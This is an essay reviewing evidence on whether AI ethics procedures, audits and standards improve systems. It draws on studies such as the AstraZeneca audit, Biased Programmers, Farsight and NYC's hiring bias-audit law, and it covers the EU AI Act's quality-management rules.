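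More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the expertise or training they need, even when this work is their job. Engineers can usually tell when an ordinary test is badly designed because they know what the software should do. They may recognise a fairness metric as a kind of test, run it correctly and still not know what a pass means. Familiarity could make this worse if it gives people confidence in a number they don't understand.

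### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

The drug company AstraZeneca already had long-established processes for managing data, quality and safety, so it should have been a good place to run ethics as a kind of quality assurance. It published a set of AI principles in November 2020 and a year later hired an outside firm to audit its conduct against them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the paper discloses as a possible source of pressure to report good news.

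The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors looked at how the company governed AI in general, then examined selected projects in more depth by interviewing managers and developers and reading their documents. They did not test any AI system, which surprised some employees. One said of the focus on documents, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

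Mökander and Floridi defend checking processes on the grounds that it requires less access to confidential code and can improve systems the company has not built yet. But they accept that such an audit can only verify claims about a company's quality management. It can't establish what a system does to people over time. If the hiring company had such an audit, the auditors could confirm that someone was responsible for measuring the selection ratio and had recorded it, but they would not measure it themselves.

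Much of the difficulty came from ordinary corporate problems. AstraZeneca's divisions work independently and understood risk differently. Researchers thought of patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Staff also could not agree on what counted as AI. One manager objected that the team was only using statistical techniques that had been standard in the industry for years. The company eventually gave up on a definition and listed examples of what its rules covered. It sometimes could not find out what data suppliers had used for the systems it bought from them. AstraZeneca spent over six months writing its principles and another year spreading them, but parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

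Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew the audit was coming, and divisions set up procedures so that they would have something to show the auditors. Some employees worried that this was the wrong reason to act. One described having to remind the team that they were doing the work because it was right, not because of the audit.

The auditors tried to avoid box-ticking by asking open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of yes-or-no questions. According to Mökander and Floridi, the most useful moments were arguments between auditors and staff over how to measure something. They found that employees accepted procedures more readily when they could see how these helped with their daily tasks, and were likely to resist any that seemed to duplicate existing checks. AstraZeneca's experience with quality management therefore gave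 the company existing processes to which it could add the new procedures, but it also gave employees a reason to ask why they needed more. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether the audit changed any AI system.

### How a procedure turns into paperwork

Critics of the procedural approach argue that companies will complete the steps and carry on as before. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many could name safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to because of deadlines, commercial pressure and employers who rewarded speed over careful work. The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", in which an organisation shows its commitment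 to ethics through documents and reports but does not consistently act on it.

These engineers already recognise the ethical issues, so if they are typical, engineers don't need ethics made more familiar. The University of Manchester researchers plan a larger survey to find out how far the findings apply to other engineers.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found much the same among people whose whole job was AI ethics. In 2023 they interviewed 26 such people from eight US technology companies. Many had set up procedures, and at one company they had built a fairness metric into the platform engineers used to compare two versions of a product, so that the number appeared automatically. But one participant said that "getting it included is one thing" and getting people to act on it was another.

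A scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures said that management brought in the ethics team three months before an important launch and told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Product teams also tended to choose quick fixes over thorough ones. For example, before some public demonstrations, one company introduced a list of blocked words that broke other systems. All of these companies had people doing ethics work, and some had the kind of process that Morley and colleagues recommend, but the ethics teams had much more control over measurements than over decisions.

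In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) judge whether this amounts to ethics washing by comparing a company's behaviour with its stated commitments. They leave motives aside, so a company can be guilty of ethics washing even if everyone in its ethics office is sincere. They call an ethics office symbolic if it has no power over what other departments do. Their main example is the Google council that Munn also criticised. Its unpaid members would have met only four times a year, and Google dissolved it after nine days.

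An office can also have power and still not do enough. It may be too small for the company it oversees, or it may let products skip review whenever a deadline is at stake. Worse, the people it should restrain may take it over and use it to hide misconduct. Biddle and colleagues concede that a powerless office could do some good, for example if its posters made a researcher think twice. They still consider such an office symbolic, because the company advertises it as doing much more.

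Engineers can carry out an ethics procedure carefully and still check the wrong thing. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking. One, who worked with data from the dark web and other sources, had turned responsible AI into a routine of "label it, audit it, validate it", which included spot checks for bias and audits of where the data came from. Do-Ngoc and Carmel regard these as meaningful safeguards. But they argue that treating responsibility as quality control narrowed the concern to whether the output was reliable, and left out whether it was legitimate to collect the data or classify people at all. The same participant thought privacy should give way wherever exploitation was taking place, and nothing in the routine would have led them to question that view.

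Another team was designing a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation and considered photographing them to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff liked the idea, but the team decided against it because the photographs could put workers at risk. A test of the finished tool would not reveal this decision. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore want developers to record what they chose not to collect and why, along with the trade-offs they made. They say a checklist alone may be too rigid for such decisions, but keeping that record would itself be a procedure, which Ethics as a Service already includes.

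### Authority, time and protection

Defenders of ethics procedures can reply that the procedures in these accounts had no authority behind them. When a product fails a safety test, somebody can stop the release. If nobody can stop a release that fails an ethics check, the check copies the form of safety testing without the power that makes testing matter. On this view, companies should make ethics review more like safety testing by giving reviewers the authority that safety engineers have, or ought to have.

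Biddle and colleagues suggest questions that would show whether a company has given its ethics office real power. They ask whether the office can refuse to approve a project and has ever done so, whether other departments follow its requirements, and how its budget and staff compare with those of the teams it oversees. A recorded refusal is stronger evidence of that power than a policy that allows refusals. These questions are philosophical proposals based on a theory of power in organisations, and the paper does not apply them systematically to real companies.

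Some of the companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had several checkpoints before release, with specific people responsible for approving each one. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before a launch and leave others for later. This gave them more influence, though product teams usually had the final say. Not all of the ethics staff objected. Several saw their job as supplying information, and one thought product managers should decide because a model also has to be useful and affordable. That argument has some merit, since extra checks could, for example, delay a system at AstraZeneca that spots dangerous reactions to a drug. But the manager making the decision usually has a launch date to meet, which is a good reason to let someone else stop the release in serious cases.

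Authority is of little use without time to investigate. The team that decided against photographs had what one member called the "luxury of time", because they worked at a research institute. Another participant in the same study, who was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship that paid for the project offered neither the money nor the contacts for this, and the developer lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished. Companies can make time for ethics work by counting it in performance targets, as some already do with documentation.

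A procedure also depends on someone being willing to write down a bad result. Alessia Vlasceanu, the lead researcher at the University of Manchester, said the engineers worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". Morley and colleagues' survey respondents felt fairly comfortable raising concerns, but fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach or that anyone would listen. The interviewees were more afraid. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper.

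Morley and colleagues suggest requiring companies to have a whistleblowing policy that auditors can check, and think trade unions or a professional body might also protect people. Biddle and colleagues propose confidential channels for reporting problems inside the company. Such channels may not be enough if the company is the problem. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies that might be failing to address them.

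### Quality, law or orders from above?

Practitioners have adopted more ethics procedures since 2021, but this does not show that the comparison with quality assurance persuaded them. Ahlawat and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they interviewed people who had tried several ways to persuade product teams and could say what worked.

Appeals to legal risk worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. A public scandal also helped for a while, since product teams let the ethics staff do almost anything that might end it. The other main strategy was to describe ethics as product quality. Some interviewees did this deliberately to avoid arguments about values, while others sincerely believed that an ethical product was a better one. It was persuasive when an ethical problem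 was also a quality problem, such as a chatbot inventing facts or insulting customers.

The argument from quality was no longer persuasive when doing the right thing offered little commercial benefit. One engineer wanted to encourage civic participation by promoting better local content, but the product team resisted because the change would affect so little of the platform's content. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a change would hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Measures of quality usually reward changes that affect many users, so they may give little weight to a small group that a system treats badly.

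This evidence comes from ethics staff, who were judging how persuasive they themselves had been. It also concerns a slightly different claim from that of Morley and colleagues, who expected practitioners to notice that ethics resembles safety testing and so to understand why it matters. The product teams in these interviews responded mostly to the prospect of happier customers, a business argument that would work equally well on people with no experience of testing.

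Other research also suggests that law and management influence whether ethics procedures are taken up. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cited regulation, including laws not yet in force, to persuade their employers to invest in ethics work. Customer interest also helped. Morley and colleagues concluded from a survey that the law was practitioners' main motive, although they inferred this largely from the prominence of privacy, where companies already had legal duties. AstraZeneca chose to have its audit, partly to prepare for future legislation and strengthen its brand. Its staff paid more attention when senior executives supported the effort.

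Relying on the law can narrow ethics as much as relying on quality does. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said their teams had switched to compliance work and now had few resources for explaining systems to users or giving users more control. Job figures suggest a similar change elsewhere. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics-focused positions fell from 58% of responsible technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew to dominate the field. These are shares, so the number of ethics jobs may have fallen by less.

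The comparison may still have helped people design the procedures. At some of the companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, ethics review was optional at first, and the staff who ran it had to ask teams one by one to take part. It became compulsory later, with support from company leaders. At one company it joined the existing reviews for privacy, accessibility and security, and product teams learned to expect it. A participant there called it "just another thing that teams have to go through" before a release. This resembles the familiarity Morley and colleagues predicted, but it came after the company had made the review compulsory. The remark could also mean that teams had come to treat the review as a formality.

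## Do procedures lead to better decisions or better systems?

A product team can pass an ethics review before every release and still ship what it would have shipped without one. Researchers have to compare what people decide or build with and without the review to find out whether it changes anything, and they have rarely done so. Of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

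Research on translational tools has the same gap. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications on evaluations of 27 tools. They distinguish usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or how far using it causes the result its designers wanted. Most of the evaluations tested usability, usually with a few people in a laboratory. A data documentation template could do well on such a test because people fill it in quickly and without complaint, yet have no effect on whether anyone misuses the data.

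The few experiments also measure different things. Several count the ethical problems that engineers notice, which is indirect evidence of better decisions and even less direct evidence of better systems. One large experiment measured the systems themselves.

### Four hundred engineers, one assignment

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's maths ability from biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers already had. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded homework assignment, and 31% of the bootcamp group had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Another 60 were freelancers with nearly four years'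 experience on average.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. Three groups received biased training data, in which the women were not typical of women in general. A company that trains a model on its past recruits has a similar problem, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The middle column below roughly matches the experiment to the terms of the debate about principles and procedures. The researchers did not make this match themselves.

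| What the engineers received | Closest equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data and no help | Ordinary practice | The comparison group |
| Representative data | The outcome of a good data check | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Biased data and a reminder that it might be biased | A principle | More accurate predictions, but mostly not because they were less biased |
| Biased data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting the bias | A translational tool | Less bias from those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

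Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. They attribute a third of the benefit of better data to engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. An engineer who believes in fairness can rarely replace the company's data, but a company could require someone to check whether the data represents the people the system will be used to judge, and pay to collect more if it doesn't. But the experiment tested the effect of better data, not a procedure for obtaining it.

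The reminder seemed intended to reduce bias, such as an algorithm guessing too low for women as a group. It helped, but mainly by reducing scattered errors, such as guesses that are too high for one woman and too low for the next. Perhaps it made engineers more careful in general without giving them a way to correct the bias it mentioned.

The guide explained in plain language how to reduce bias, and the engineers who understood it did so. Most did not understand it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. In the trial's registered plan, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had warned that programmers might not understand the techniques, or might ignore or misapply them. It is also hard to tell how much the guide helped the engineers who understood it, because the researchers chose at random who received it but not who understood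 it. Those engineers may have been better at the job anyway.

This result counts against simply giving engineers a method. It is weaker evidence about procedures in the sense that Morley and colleagues intended, because nobody reviewed the engineers' plans or checked whether they had followed the guide. A reviewer might have caught the engineers who ignored the guide, but one who only asked whether they had applied a correction might have passed those who applied it wrongly.

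The experiment also had something like a release gate, because students had to reach a set level of accuracy to pass the assignment. The researchers randomly gave some students a higher threshold and varied the extra credit for doing better. Those with representative data responded more strongly to these incentives than the others. If that holds in companies, a strict test at the end of a project will achieve less when the team has had unrepresentative data from the start.

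Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms. This counts slightly against relying on engineers with the right attitudes, although the test measures automatic associations between gender and careers, not principles. But men's algorithms tended to make the same mistakes as other men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

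The biggest reason for caution is that correcting the bias against women also earned an engineer a better mark for accuracy, because the 20,000 people in the final test were representative. The bank choosing a cut-off for loans, by contrast, would have to give up profit to equalise its approval rates, and the experiment provides little evidence on whether a reminder or a guide would persuade it to do so. The published summary also gives the direction of most effects but not their size.

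### Does a datasheet help engineers notice?

Engineers have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and the vignettes in the ACM experiment pointed the problem out to them. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems. A datasheet is a standard document that records where a dataset came from, what it contains and what people should and shouldn't use it for.

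Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning a project. An imaginary chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs as possible training data, of which about 70% showed men and about 90% showed white people. Boyd also gave 11 of the engineers, chosen at random, a datasheet, and did not mention ethics until the end.

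Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. That is encouraging, but a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets would occur by chance about one time in seven if they made no difference. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The datasheet also disclosed some of the problems itself, including that most of the people in the photographs were white men and that they might not have agreed to this use.

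The recordings are more persuasive than the count. One engineer skimmed the datasheet, joking about how little of it mattered to the task, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. Nobody had, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A principle might have had the same effect on someone who remembered it, but this engineer came across the question in the datasheet without looking for it.

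Asking engineers directly about ethical problems may work nearly as well as giving them a datasheet, and it takes much less effort. When Boyd interviewed the engineers afterwards, all eight who had no datasheet and had not yet raised a problem came up with one, five of them only after a direct question about ethical or legal issues. Boyd suggests that companies could ask such a question, preferably at irregular intervals, because people who hear it at every meeting may get into the habit of answering no.

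Engineers who noticed the same problem proposed different remedies. Those who wanted to change the mix of faces disagreed about the target. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, others wanted to match the shops' customers or the American population, and one wanted to match the population of criminals. Two wanted whatever mix would make the software equally accurate for everyone. One engineer, who had no datasheet, planned to darken photographs of light-skinned people automatically. Another considered the same idea but dropped it after realising that facial features differ too. All of them had noticed the bias, so a study that measured only what they noticed would rate them equally.

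Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to race and policing. Boyd also wrote a candid datasheet, but in a company, someone with other work to do has to fill it in. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers had 14 practitioners at a large technology company answer questions from a datasheet. Deng and colleagues report that the practitioners' usual documentation had little connection to fairness. If a datasheet doesn't say who is missing from the data, the next engineer who reads it could be falsely reassured.

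### Longer lists of harms

Farsight, the tool that ten practitioners helped to design, works inside the software where developers write instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports of related AI incidents and suggests who might use the product and who it might harm. *Farsight* (2024) describes an experiment with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each first listed the possible harms of a tool that summarises emails, then practised on a different product with one of three aids. Finally, they listed the possible harms of a tool that summarises articles, without help.

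The three aids were the full version of Farsight, a simpler version, and a written guide that combined Microsoft's four-step process for thinking about harm with a catalogue of 20 kinds of harm. The guide is close to what many companies would call a procedure.

After practising with Farsight, people listed 2.4 more harms unaided than they had before, and those who had used the simpler version listed three more. The written guide produced no gain. The researchers suspect that it was tiring, because three people listed fewer harms after using it. Participants who used both the guide and either version of Farsight also listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide. Two procedures with the same aim can therefore have quite different effects, and the better one here was built into the software, as Morley and colleagues had recommended for ethics prompts.

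Listing more harms does not necessarily mean listing more important ones. Raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity, and the scores did not improve significantly with any of the aids. But the raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so they could easily have missed a real change in quality. A longer list may also make it harder for a developer to decide which harm to fix.

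In the recordings, most participants started by looking for harms that would occur if the software failed, for example by getting a summary wrong. The researchers liken this to failure mode and effects analysis. After using any of the three aids, more of them began with who would use the product and what might happen to those people. They considered, for example, students using an accurate summariser to cheat. One participant described moving from "a very engineering" perspective towards the people affected. This is awkward for the comparison with safety testing, because the participants' familiar way of thinking had caused them to miss harms that occur even when the software works correctly.

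### Engineers who don't want to take part

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied how to reach practitioners who have no particular interest in AI ethics. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training courses with step-by-step instructions. The organisation's data scientists largely ignored these materials. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

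Clear steps did not help these people because they saw no reason to take them. Nahar and colleagues tried to supply a reason with "sticky stories", short, surprising accounts of how a practitioner's own kind of system could hurt someone. In one, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps putting off its maintenance until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

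The researchers compared these sticky stories with more ordinary stories of AI harm in a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in the subject. Those who read the sticky stories spent roughly ten times as long identifying harms and found about five times as many new categories of harm. The result partly supports McNamara and colleagues' suggestion that developers should connect their decisions with known scandals. But Nahar and colleagues found that famous cases could backfire, because practitioners had seen so many headlines about biased hiring software and crashing cars that they had stopped paying attention and didn't think the cases were relevant to their own work.

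A sticky story is neither a principle nor a procedure, but a company could put one at the top of a hazard analysis, where it might lead an engineer to take the rest of the form seriously. The study did not follow participants back to their jobs, so nobody knows whether the stories changed a product or whether a twentieth story would work as well as the first.

### What a real test would need

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe the study needed to show that a procedure improves systems. Researchers would randomly choose which organisations use the procedure, help them fix the problems it uncovers, and reassess their systems over several years. They would compare the results with those of organisations that used another approach or carried on as usual. Kim and colleagues considered such a study a separate project and did not attempt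 it.

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure in which outside assessors interview everyone connected with a system, from the executives who wanted it to the people it affects. The assessors then grade each stage of the work on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and its results. The separate grades would let researchers check whether teams with better processes build better systems. For now, Kim and colleagues rely on the "widely accepted premise" that they do.

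The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. The first tagged business documents, and its owner had already scrapped it. Interviews revealed that managers had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, and that the developers had built "something that no one was asking for". The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and a staff member who used it could find no concrete information about what happened to people afterwards. These findings are useful, but the first came too late to help, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers did not collect the systems' data or performance records, so they could not check the part of their scale that covers results.

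Six experts in auditing and governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. They expected it to work and found its structure familiar because it resembled the internal governance of well-run companies. Their responses are better evidence that the procedure is familiar than that it works. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

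A trial may be worth the trouble even though companies differ. Berman and colleagues point out that schools and hospitals differ too, yet researchers in education and medicine have developed standards for testing whether an intervention works. The US Department of Education runs a clearinghouse that judges the quality of studies of new teaching methods. A more serious difficulty is deciding what to count. Researchers can agree on how many pupils learned to read, but they would have to choose a definition of fairness before they could say which company's systems had improved.

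### Surgical checklists and quality certificates

Surgeons have tested a procedure on a much larger scale. Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

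Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use surgical checklists and report publicly on how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the adjusted death rate only fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

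Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. The eight hospitals had volunteered and had help introducing the checklist, while some staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit, since it had no comparison group and other things may have improved at the same time. Whichever explanation is right, a company that reports a completed ethics checklist for every release has given little evidence that the checklist helps. Ontario could at least find out whether its checklist helped, because hospitals already counted deaths.

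Quality management has a better record, though researchers have measured it differently. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management systems, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster and paid better. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Companies chose whether to adopt the standard, so some of the difference may come from the kind of manager who seeks a certificate. The clearest gains were also in things every company already wants, such as sales, whereas an ethics procedure often has to protect people whose losses never appear in the company's accounts.

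### Principles against procedures

None of these studies directly compares principles with procedures. Cowgill and colleagues came closest when they gave one group a reminder and another the same reminder with a technical guide. The reminder alone worked better, but most engineers did not follow the guide, and neither group had to go through a review or record its decisions. The Farsight experiment compared different aids to imagining harm, and the ACM experiment tested only a code of ethics. Industry has few controlled experiments of any kind, so a direct trial, if one exists, would be unusual.

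The studies' results can't be compared directly, because Boyd measured whether engineers noticed a problem, while McNamara and colleagues measured what they would do about one. Seven of 11 engineers noticed a problem in the datasheet study, and codes did not change the answers to 11 vignettes, but this difference doesn't show that datasheets work and codes fail. The engineer who planned to darken the photographs would have counted as a success in a study like Boyd's, but might have counted as a failure in one like McNamara and colleagues'.

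Researchers could adapt Cowgill and colleagues' design for a direct trial. Several hundred engineers would build the same system from the same flawed data. Some would receive a statement that the system must be fair, and others would have to check the data against the population the system will serve and get a colleague's approval before training a model. The researchers would then run every finished system on the same people and compare the errors. To include the kind of choice the bank faces, they would have to reward the engineers for something that conflicts with fairness, such as profit.

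## What happened when laws and standards required such procedures?

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners were already citing future laws to win support for ethics work. The European Union's AI Act largely makes the comparison with quality assurance official, because it requires some companies to run a quality management system for their AI. Those rules do not apply yet. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, so it provides better evidence of what happens when a procedure becomes compulsory.

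### Quality management as a legal duty

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Most of these requirements must be met by the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under their own name, so a company that builds a tool for its own recruiters to screen applicants is also a provider.

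Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to set up a quality management system and document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists 13 things the system must cover. Several would be familiar to any quality manager, such as design control, record-keeping and a framework for assigning responsibilities. Others concern AI more directly, including how the provider collects, labels and filters data. The provider must also manage risks, monitor the AI system after release and report serious incidents.

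One item closely matches the three stages that Morley and colleagues proposed. It requires "examination, test and validation procedures" before, during and after development. The provider must decide how often to carry them out. Small companies can run a simpler system if it protects people equally well. Banks can mostly rely on the internal governance that financial law already requires, but they still need the Act's procedures for managing risk, monitoring and reporting incidents.

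Article 17 contains little guidance on how to do any of this. The details come from technical standards, which the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write.

### What the draft standard added

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 draft of the standard for Article 17, defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft notes that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality also covers what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a screener that discriminates unlawfully is a poor-quality product even if every employer who buys it is satisfied.

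The table applies some of the draft's requirements to the hiring company's screener.

| Subject | What the draft required | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Make them complete, unambiguous, possible to check and consistent with one another | Choose a fairness metric and write it down |
| Tests | Plan them in advance, with numerical limits or other verifiable measures of success | Set a minimum selection ratio before seeing the results |
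| Release | Finish validation before the system goes on the market or into use | Hold back a new version until then |
| Responsibility | Give a specific role the job of approving measures that reduce risk | Appoint someone who can reject a weak fix |
| Monitoring | Track the system in use, drawing on feedback from the people it affects | Collect rejected applicants' complaints as well as monthly ratios |
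| Serious incidents | Report them within 15 days at most, and sooner if someone dies | Tell the authorities if the screener has broken discrimination law |

Because the draft says requirements must not conflict, a company usually can't require both equal selection rates and equalised odds. The draft does not specify which to choose. It also lets each company set its own numerical limits, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept quite different gaps between groups. Morley and colleagues wanted that flexibility, but also wanted an outside board to check whether the choice was justifiable.

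The draft is weaker on consultation. Standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. An annex describes a thorough process for consulting affected people, which starts before design begins and may lead the provider to change the system's purpose. But the main text says only that the provider "should consider" such consultation. It then gives the example of a recruitment system, for which "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives", so an engineer could reasonably be unsure whether consultation is required. The draft says only that the provider "can" set up confidential channels for staff to report concerns, which might have helped the engineers in the Manchester interviews.

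### Missed deadlines

The standards were meant to be ready well before the rules took effect. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

Lawmakers responded by delaying parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

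CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version of the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October. The listing creates what the Commission's *General FAQ* calls a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, an authority that thinks the provider has broken the corresponding rules has to prove it.

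CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that standards like this one help turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". Morley and colleagues predicted something similar, and neither claim has been tested. By late October, EN 18286 was the only one of the requested standards that the Commission had listed. Those on risk management, data quality and human oversight were still in development. An engineer who starts preparing now therefore has an official account of how to organise the checks, but not the official standards for much of what to check. Getting this far has taken more than three years, which suggests that writing the procedures is a large part of the problem, even after the principles are agreed.

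### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that did not want to wait could already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The standard covers policies, objectives, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits, regular improvement, and assessments of how AI systems could affect people and society. Independent bodies can audit organisations against the standard and certify those that meet it.

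The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, within a scope it agrees with the auditor. It does not certify that any product is accurate, safe or fair. The organisation decides which of the standard's suggested controls it needs and explains why it left out the others. The hiring company could hold a valid certificate while its screener had a selection ratio of 0.6, if it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision to accept that risk and followed its own rules. A customer who reads "certified responsible AI" on the company's website could easily think the certificate covers the company's products too.

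The same problem exists outside AI. An ISO 9001 certificate, for example, doesn't show that a particular car has good brakes. But car buyers can also look at crash tests, whereas job applicants usually have no equivalent.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because its goals and definitions do not match those of the Act. The European draft, EN 18286, uses several of its clauses but replaces the organisation's own objectives with legal ones. It is still a standard for managing an organisation. The European arrangement is stronger, at least on paper, because the Act separately requires the product itself to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

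### capAI

Researchers began designing ways to assess AI systems under the Act long before it was final. In 2022 Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues published *capAI*, a procedure for checking whether a system conforms to the Commission's original proposal. Floridi and Jakob Mökander, another of *capAI*'s designers, had worked on the ethics-based audits described earlier.

capAI produces three documents. The main one is an internal review protocol, which the designers describe as a tool for quality assurance and risk management. It follows a system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and examines whether the organisation could prevent a failure, respond to it and put it right. The second document is a datasheet with the information that providers of high-risk systems would have to enter in a public EU database. The third is a scorecard for customers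 and the public, which summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

For the screener, the design stage would include writing down which values the company wants the system to respect, and the evaluation stage would include testing whether it does. This combines principles and procedures, much as Ethics as a Service did. It also goes beyond a management certificate because the review covers a particular system.

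However, the internal review is confidential, so outsiders mostly see the company's summary of it. The Act has a similar weakness, because providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including hiring tools, can assess their own conformity without an independent body. Of the arrangements Morley and colleagues describe, this is much closer to the company running everything than to dividing the work between the company and an outside board. capAI could make such a self-assessment more thorough, but its designers presented the method without testing whether companies that used it built better systems.

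### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than the AI Act, but it has been in operation longer. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten working days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

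For a tool that selects people, the city's rules require auditors to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one. The result, called the "impact ratio", is the same as the selection ratio.

Some tools give every candidate a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women score above it. The rates are 60% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

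Using the median makes the calculation simple but can hide disparities in who gets interviewed. If 250 men and 250 women scored above the median, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0, even if the employer then interviewed only the top 50 candidates and 45 of them were men. The audit would be correct but would not show that disparity.

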